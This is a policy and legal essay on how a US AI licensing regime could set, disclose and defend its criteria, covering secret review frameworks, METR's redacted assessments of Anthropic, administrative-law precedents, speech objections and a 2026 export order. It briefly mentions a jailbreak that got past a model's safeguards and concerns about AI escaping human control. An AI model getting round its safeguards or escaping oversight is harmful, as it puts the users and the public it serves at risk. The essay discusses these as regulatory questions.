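Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the documents on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or its thresholds. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages, including seven for the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

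The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a cybersecurity law and the privilege that protects internal deliberations. For 28 records that identify the trusted partners, it also claimed commercial confidentiality, because the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Either somebody classified it afterwards or the official was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

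A secret benchmark is easier to defend than a secret framework, because a foreign intelligence service that knew which hacking tasks alarmed the NSA would learn something about American defences. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. Neither reason explains why a developer may not read how to apply, how long a review lasts or what happens when it ends.

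Critics have focused on those omissions. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that safety researchers cannot tell whether the review would catch a failure like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place, so outsiders cannot count the reviews.

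Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. If a licence ever depended on such a document, those three companies would have helped to write requirements that their competitors could not read.

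### What METR saw at Anthropic

Commercial secrecy causes similar trouble even when everyone involved wants an outside check. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results for unreleased models and interviews with employees. They estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

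According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

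Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the material was commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious, because if AI development is dangerously fast, an explanation of how to speed it up is a hazard. But Anthropic would also want to withhold the material if there were no danger, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction is due to safety and how much to commercial interest.

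METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is the harder problem for a regulator. One trusted reader can confirm a figure in a confidential file, but if competent readers could disagree about what the file means, the public needs to know why that reader reached a particular conclusion.

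In an earlier case, a public summary left out details that were in the private document. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

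If the legal limit had been two, the public version would have indicated a pass, while the private version would have been inconclusive. A regulator that relies on confidential evidence should therefore publish the estimate and its uncertainty even when it cannot publish the evidence, since knowing the figure 1.97 does not help a rival train a model.

### Public limits in export control

For decades, the US government has published export thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessing products classified. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, compares this practice to AI testing in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

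For example, export rules have long singled out encryption with a symmetric key of more than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so key length is a fair guide to how hard a message is to read. An exporter can check the key length in its own design and know that the product needs attention from the licensing office, without learning how quickly the NSA could break the code.

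AI has no equally convenient number, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it can hack. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, backed by classified tests.

Export thresholds also do less than a licensing criterion must, because they determine only whether a product needs a licence. Officials then consider the buyer and the destination before granting one. Under a similar AI rule, a developer would know that its model must be tested, but not what result would keep the model off the market.

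### Paying for a rival's data

Pesticide law deals with trade secrets. A company that wants to register a pesticide in the United States must give the EPA studies of its effects on health and the environment, which can cost millions of dollars. If a second company wants to sell the same chemical, the agency could make it repeat the studies or let it rely on the first company's results. Repeating them wastes money and animals, but letting the second company use them for free would give companies less reason to register a chemical first.

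In 1978, Congress amended the pesticide law to limit when the EPA may use one company's data to support a rival's application. For a new active ingredient, the EPA needs the first company's permission for ten years after registration. Otherwise, a rival may rely on a study by offering to pay for it, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two companies cannot agree. Fifteen years after the study was submitted, rivals may use it for free. The amendments also opened most health and safety results to the public while protecting details such as manufacturing processes.

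Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on the data it submitted, challenged the law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto's claim depended on what the law promised when the company submitted its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets or use them for another applicant without consent. Breaking that promise could be a taking, for which Monsanto could claim compensation. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 amendments, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products.

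An AI testing law should state, before developers submit any models, that the agency may use the results to write general rules, and should specify which parts it may publish. If officials promise confidentiality to win cooperation and Congress later changes the terms, developers could seek compensation for material they submitted before the change.

The bargain may also be weaker for software than for pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for property. It distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides are dangerous. A developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that it is dangerous like pesticides, probably citing the test results.

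The payment scheme has a narrower use for AI. A pesticide maker wants its rival's data because both sell the same chemical, but results for one AI model do not show that another is safe. Developers could still share the cost of human studies. If one company paid 200 people to attempt a laboratory task without AI, every later applicant could use the same comparison group and pay a share.

### Findings about a group of models

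An agency could publish what it learned about many models without naming any of them, as the EPA did with confidential data on dyes. METR tried something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the dye industry, and CAISI has agreements with only five. With so few, readers can often tell which company a result belongs to. Suppose an agency publishes the average score of each developer's newest model on a hacking test. In January, four developers average 28%. In March a fifth developer submits its first model, nothing else changes, and the average rises to 30%. Anyone can calculate that the new model scored 5 × 30 − 4 × 28 = 38%.

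Developers can work out more than the public can, because each can subtract its own score from the total. If three of the five have published their scores, the other two can calculate each other's exactly. Publishing ranges instead of averages would help, but not always. GAO did not name the platforms in its detailed findings, but it had named the four it tested and reported that all four supplied usable information, so readers know the main result for each.

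The agency could better conceal developers' identities by pooling results over time. If five developers each release four models a year, it has 20 results a year to group. It might then report that every model that solved more than a quarter of the short hacking tasks also completed a full attack on a practice network, and that no model below that level did. Such a finding would support a threshold without identifying a company. A developer that led on every test would still be hard to disguise, and the agency could not hide much if it had to disclose the data behind its rule.

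Once licensing began, the results would become partly public anyway. Any model on sale would have passed, and if a company announced a model but did not release it, customers and investors would ask why. So anonymity matters mainly during the years of testing before licensing begins.

### Published limits with hidden questions

The agency could publish the ability it tests, the scoring rules and the pass mark, but keep the questions secret. Britain's AISI did something similar in its virus-recovery study, publishing the cut-off for a workable protocol but not the details of its high-risk tasks.

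Developers would need a practice set to predict their results on a secret test. Suppose the agency refuses any model that solves 25 or more of 100 secret tasks, and gives developers another 100 tasks drawn at random from the same pool. A model that solves 15 practice tasks would fail the secret test about one time in twenty. A model that solves 22 would fail about one time in three, so its developer would know to reduce the dangerous ability before applying. The agency could check that the two sets were equally hard by running several open-weight models on both.

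Even a practice set of biology questions could be hazardous. The agency could lend it to developers under a confidentiality agreement, though this would somewhat disadvantage academics and small companies that might want to challenge the test. A developer refused a licence would also want to see the questions its model had failed. The FDA's refusal to name its experts in the Panalba case troubled a judge, and a developer could object to secret questions on the same grounds.

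### Reviewers with access

Someone outside the agency and the company could read the secret material and report on it. METR has done this for Anthropic several times on different terms. For its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

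Anthropic has since loosened the terms for a separate arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR may describe the redactions and dispute them. Reviewers with narrower access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

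These terms last only as long as the company wants them to. A testing law could make them binding, and could also require the agency to give reviewers with security clearances access to the classified benchmark. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so the law would need to stop officials from excluding people for being critical.

Reviewers can catch a misleading summary, as METR did over the factor of two, but it is more doubtful that they can give a regulator its standard. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards on opaque judgement, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. Her objection is strongest for loss of control and weaker for hacking, where a reviewer can confirm that an attack worked. It would make sense for private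 reviewers to check whether the agency had applied a published rule correctly, and for a public process to choose the rule.

### Publishing later

Some secrets lose their value quickly. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that by then the public had learned more from OpenAI and its reviewers than from the government.

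A testing law could set publication dates in advance. The agency might publish a model's scores when the developer replaced the model or after 12 months, whichever came first, and release test questions when it retired them. It could withhold attack methods until developers had fixed the flaws, though a method that works on downloaded weights may never be safe to publish. De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Publishing those figures would reveal no technical secrets and could start at once.

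Classified results are likely to stay secret much longer unless Congress intervenes. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, an official who cannot set an earlier date normally marks a document for release after ten years. S. 2938's programme would end after seven years, so officials drafting licensing rules in its last year could not yet publish classified results from its first year.

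## What would a court require of the criteria?

A developer that loses months of sales because its model failed a test will probably sue, and the agency will have to defend its criterion before judges who may know little about AI. American courts review federal agencies mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They check whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, and whether the agency followed the right procedure and had good reasons.

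### The power to refuse

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so even if the Energy Department found many dangerous models under S. 2938, it would need a second law before it could hold one back.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing law is a safe basis for licensing. NIST can set technical standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration cited in its 2023 order on AI, mainly helps the government obtain supplies, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could justify keeping software off the market.

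A vague new law might not be enough either. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not make the power industry shift from coal to cleaner sources without clear authorisation from Congress, because the change would restructure a large part of the economy. Mark and Scher have no doubt that judges would apply the same reasoning to AI licensing. Scher works at MIRI, which favours strict controls on AI, so this warning comes from the side that supports regulation. A law that told an agency to "promote AI safety" would invite a legal challenge, while one that explicitly let it refuse the release of a frontier model would at least establish that it had that power.

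Judges will also decide for themselves what the law covers. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, although the Supreme Court did so less often in later years, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. The Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency's reading can still persuade a judge if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

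Suppose a licensing law covers "release", and the agency reads that word to include use by the developer's own staff. The agency would have a practical reason, since the Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A judge who thought "release" meant giving the model to outsiders would still rule against the agency, however many years of testing experience it had. If Congress had expressly told the agency to define the term, the court would check only that the definition stayed within the limits Congress had set and that the agency had reasoned properly.

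### Reasons, data and proof of danger

Suppose Congress passes a clear licensing law, and the agency refuses a licence to any model that solves 25% or more of the dangerous tasks in its tests. A developer could challenge that rule on several grounds.

A court would probably start with the number in the criteria. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It dropped the order in 1981 because most carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could detach and leave off. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under that ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its decision, and it may not overlook an important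 part of the problem or contradict its own evidence.

The AI agency would therefore have to explain why it chose 25% over 20% or 30%, and why it refused models above that threshold instead of requiring better safeguards. A judge would not expect it to prove that 25% was the ideal figure, but "our experts thought this was about right" would be a weak answer if the file showed no reasoning behind it.

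Years of test results under an access-only mandate would help the agency fill that file, but they could also help a developer challenge the limit. Some models that scored above 25% would have gone on sale in that time, and if none had contributed to a disaster, the developer would argue that the limit contradicted the evidence. The agency could reply that a few years without a disaster prove little about rare events. If such models created a 5% chance of a disaster each year, there would still be about a 70% chance of seeing none in seven years. That reply rebuts the developer's argument, but it does not show that the 5% figure is right.

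The developer would also ask to see the data. In *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged the EPA's limits on dust from new plants. The agency had based the limits on tests at a few plants and had not given the companies the details in time to comment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, sent the limits back because companies cannot usefully criticise data that only the agency has seen. The EPA supplied more explanation, and the court upheld the limits in 1975. The Supreme Court has never adopted this disclosure requirement, and Brett Kavanaugh questioned its legal basis in 2008 as a D.C. Circuit judge, but an agency would be unwise to count on a court abandoning it.

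Classified tests make disclosure much harder. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the duty to invite public comment, and Mark and Scher think AI licensing might qualify. Even if it does, the agency may still have to justify its decision in court. Judges can read classified material in private, so they could check the agency's account, but the developer would be unable to answer it.

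A third challenge would be that the agency had not shown enough danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1 because benzene causes leukaemia and no level was known to be safe. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. Most of its evidence came from much higher exposures, and it had assumed that some risk remained at 10 parts per million without estimating how much.

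Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He did not require precise figures, and he let OSHA make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain. OSHA collected better evidence and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

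An AI agency would struggle to produce an estimate like OSHA's second one. Suppose it assumes that 200 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, that one in a thousand succeeds without AI, and that a model scoring 25% doubles their chances. The model would then cause 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. If only two people a year try, it would cause one every 500 years. The test score is the same in both cases, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how many people try, which no evaluation of the model can measure.

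Whether the agency needs such an estimate depends on the licensing law. Stevens took the requirement of significant risk from the wording of the workplace safety law, and Congress could word an AI licensing law differently. The ruling that ended the EPA's asbestos ban, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), also depended on the wording of a law. The Toxic Substances Control Act at the time required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection, and to support its choice with substantial evidence. The EPA had spent ten years on the rule, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that it had mainly compared a near-total ban with doing nothing.

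The judges also objected to the costs. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges also found that the agency had not properly weighed the dangers of asbestos substitutes. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the law until after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

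If Congress copied the 1976 wording into an AI law, the agency could refuse to license a model only after showing that filters, customer checks or a limited release would not be enough. It would have to test the model under each of those arrangements, so a single score from testing it without safeguards would not support a refusal.

Courts defer more to an agency when it makes a scientific prediction. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when it assessed new reactors, that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could prove this, but the Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and judged that cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations balanced this one. The Court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions in its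 own field "at the frontiers of science".

*Baltimore Gas* is the best precedent for an AI licensing agency, since the link between a test score and a future attack is also a prediction. An agency could probably defend the estimate of 200 would-be attackers if it explained the number's source and uncertainty and showed how other figures would change the result. It would have a stronger claim to deference on hacking, where the NSA has worked for decades, than on loss of control, where nobody has much experience. But 18 days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency in *State Farm* for ignoring an obvious alternative, so deference to predictions does not excuse that failure.

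### Building a standard through single refusals

An agency can refuse products without first writing a general rule, by applying a broad statutory standard to one application at a time and working out the details as it goes. This would suit AI, because rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher estimate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Those steps alone could take eight months, long enough for METR's time horizons to quadruple if they keep doubling about every four months. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from much of the rulemaking process.

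The Supreme Court considered a less formal way of setting licensing criteria in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Under a 2009 law, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the agency extended this requirement to e-cigarettes. It then published guidance, held meetings and answered questions, but did not issue a binding rule on which studies a company needed.

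In 2021 the FDA refused more than a million applications for flavoured e-cigarettes, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Regulation by Adjudication*, which is hostile to this way of making policy. The FDA's main objection was that the companies had not shown that fruit and dessert flavours helped adult smokers quit or switch more than tobacco flavour did, which would have been a reason to accept the risk of attracting children. Two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, sued, and in January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit ruled for them, finding that the FDA had sent them on "a wild goose chase".

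Hall's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C* lists the four changes of position the companies alleged. The table gives the Court's answer to each.

| What the companies alleged | The Supreme Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The FDA had said that long or randomised studies were unnecessary, then refused products for lacking them | No change of position |
| It had let applicants choose which products to compare, then insisted on a comparison with tobacco flavour | No change of position |
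| It had treated some types of device as a lower priority, then refused flavoured products of every type | No change of position |
| It had called marketing plans critical, then refused products without considering the plans | The FDA admitted the change, and the Fifth Circuit had to reconsider whether it mattered |

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Fifth Circuit's decision. It described the FDA as "feeling its way towards a final stance", and found that guidance labelled as preliminary or non-binding had not promised the companies that any particular study would be enough. The Court accepted that the FDA could work out the meaning of the statutory standard while reviewing applications, and that Congress had left the agency to decide what counted as a well-controlled investigation or other valid scientific evidence. In its commentary *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*,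 the law firm Carlton Fields reads the decision as a reminder that agencies still receive deference after *Loper Bright*.

An agency that actually changes its policy must also show that it knows it is changing course, give good reasons, and take account of companies that seriously relied on the old policy. The reasons need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. An AI agency that replaced its tests every year could meet these conditions fairly easily if it explained each revision, but it could not move a developer's model from one version of the tests to the next without saying so.

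The Court did not decide the largest question, whether the FDA should have made its standard through public rulemaking, as the companies argued. The justices had not agreed to hear that issue. They observed that agencies are generally free to develop standards through rulemaking or case-by-case decisions unless Congress provides otherwise, a principle that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). They also did not consider outside parties' arguments that the tobacco law was too vague or gave the FDA too much power.

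Lower courts are now filling that gap inconsistently. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's refusal of menthol e-cigarettes made by VDX. VDX had argued that the agency's comparison with tobacco flavour was a "tobacco product standard", a kind of rule that needs public comment. The judges disagreed because, as FDA Law Blog reports, the comparison was "a balancing test, not a ban". In August the same court ruled for other e-cigarette companies on a related point. Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) explains that, in the judges' view, the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, which the agency must now rethink or adopt properly. According to Keller and Heckman, another law firm, the FDA could consider comparisons with tobacco flavour. The dispute was over whether it could treat them as binding in every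 case without first inviting comments.

For AI, this suggests that an agency could begin by judging each model on its own facts, but the more uniform its decisions became, the greater the risk that a court would require public comment. Weighing one model's hacking ability against its safeguards and benefits looks like a balancing test, while refusing every model that scores 25% looks like a rule. Developers can predict the second approach much more easily, so the more workable a criterion becomes, the stronger the case that the agency must put it through public comment. An agency that starts with single decisions should therefore expect to write a rule later. The FDA did so when it turned its reasons for banning Panalba into a general regulation, and a court made it go back and invite comments.

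Secrecy would make case-by-case decisions worse for developers. In The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), law professor Erika Lietzan finds the Supreme Court's ruling unremarkable but argues that deciding case by case undermines the rule of law, because companies have to piece the rules together from whatever they can learn about individual decisions. If the AI agency classified its reasons, each developer would know only about its own refusals.

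An AI agency also should not expect to start with the FDA's reputation in court. Lietzan cites the leading casebook on food and drug law, which reports that no company has ever persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal of a new drug application. The FDA built that record over decades, and it benefits from laws that make the applicant prove its case. A company with weak evidence loses even if the agency cannot show that its product is harmful. Placing the same burden of proof on AI developers would be very useful to a regulator, unless a court decided that an AI model was a form of speech.

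### Is a model licence a licence to speak?

In 1963 Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister, led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city's law let commissioners refuse a permit whenever they thought public welfare, decency or morals required it. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. A law that makes people get a licence before they express themselves needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards", because otherwise officials can refuse people whose opinions they dislike.

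Opponents of AI licensing can argue that it restrains speech in advance, because people use language models to write and learn, and refusing a license would block a model's text before anyone had read it. On that view, a standard such as "unacceptable risk" would be far too loose, since an administration could apply it to a model whose political answers it disliked. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech, so it is uncertain how far this argument would go.

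Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no person reads. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, judges protected readable source code on similar reasoning, though the ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, partly because the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. So a licensing law might survive a First Amendment challenge over weights and still face one over users' speech.

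One reply is that the government would be regulating what a model does, regardless of what it expresses. Courts have upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection because the limits were aimed at its function. A content-neutral law need only serve an important public interest, and preventing catastrophes surely is one. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a content-neutral permit system needs fewer procedural safeguards than a content-based one, but it must still give officials adequate standards.

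Critics can answer that a test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent examines the words themselves, and that training a model to pass may change its answers on other subjects. Mark and Scher take both points seriously and accept that a court might treat at least some tests as regulating content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that laws rarely meet.

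The government might still succeed in defending its criteria in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the government could rely on that case to defend a rule about biological weapons, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract.

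The speech objection matters most for the burden of proof. Mark and Scher explain that when a licence restricts expression, officials must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. In the earlier example, a model that solved between 5 and 15 of 40 dangerous tasks could be on either side of the 25% line. The agency could refuse it a licence under a law like the FDA's, which puts the burden on the developer, but the model could go on sale if the speech rules applied, because the burden would be on the government. A regulator could reduce the risk that the speech rules apply by testing actions, such as whether a model can break into a practice network, because that kind of test would be harder to describe as censorship than one that scores written answers.

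### The June 2026 export-control order

The American government has blocked a frontier model once, without any published criteria. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that cited national security authorities. By the company's account, the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

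The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

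The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, had reportedly shown the government how to get past Fable 5's protections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily.

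With a published criterion, officials could have settled much of this disagreement by measuring how much help the jailbreak gave an attacker, running the same test on GPT-5.5 and comparing both results with a threshold. Instead, White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so probably no developer could have met that condition. The order also cut off the institute while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

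The legal basis was open to challenge too. Tech Policy Press pointed out that export rules deal mostly with the transfer of an identifiable item, but people used Fable 5 over the internet while its weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have decided that question without deferring to the Commerce Department.

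The lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, maker of software for lawyers that depended on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under two laws on export and emergency powers and of violating the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic did not join the case.

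Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have met a serious obstacle, because most of that Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review, does not apply to decisions under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But the requirement to give reasons that fit the evidence, which the Supreme Court enforced in *State Farm*, might not have applied.

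No court reached these questions. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and promised to let federal authorities test its models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its case within a week of the models' return. The government's legal theory therefore went untested, and the government remained free to use it again.

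A separate dispute suggests what a court might have done. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the Pentagon's measures illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no "articulable basis" for believing that it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In Anthropic's narrower case in Washington, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. With no published criteria to apply, the judges had to assess the government's motives, and they disagreed about how much to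 trust it.

### Review by the EU courts

In the EU, a developer could ask the General Court to cancel a European Commission decision that restricted its model, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made an obvious mistake. But they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a merger of packaging companies.

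The EU courts have been more willing than the American justices in the Benzene case to let officials act before establishing how large a risk is. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines that people need. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban, but the court upheld it in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The court held that officials may act as a precaution before they have full proof, and may depart from expert advice if they explain why, but they need a scientific assessment and cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk. Under that approach, the Commission could probably restrict a model based on credible test results without calculating how many attacks it would cause.

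Other requirements are stricter. EU measures must be proportionate, so a developer can always argue that a milder restriction would have been enough. American law allowed that argument in the asbestos case only because Congress had written it into the statute. The Commission must also give reasons and hear the company before deciding, though it does not generally have to invite public comments on the standard it applies. Its decisions apply during a court challenge unless a judge suspends them. The Commission has not yet restricted a model under the AI Act, so judges have not had to decide how much evidence makes a concern about a model "serious and substantiated".

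## Which licensing criteria could be written, and what would a testing law have to collect?

A judge reviewing a refused license would ask what the regulator measured and why the result justified keeping the model off the market. The regulator's answer would depend on the kind of criterion it applied. It could set limits on what a model can do or on how easily its safeguards fail. It could also refuse models that add to the risk from those already released, let experts judge the developer's whole case for safety, or apply a broad standard of harm.

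### A limit on what a model can do

Under a capability threshold, the regulator refuses any model that scores above a set level on a test of a dangerous skill. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that capabilities are a more direct measure of danger than computing power, but that governments often learn what a model can do only after training. That is a serious problem for a law on training, but less of one for a licence to release, because the tests come after training anyway. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, would start instead with thresholds for computing power and money, and perhaps add one for capability as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

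Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a team of mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, doubt that regulators could write good limits. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they argue that approval tests work best when they imitate how people use a product, as crash tests imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has no particular use, and its developer may not know at launch what customers will do with it. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one to testing for a single danger, because a tester can check whether a model can break into a network without knowing how most customers use it.

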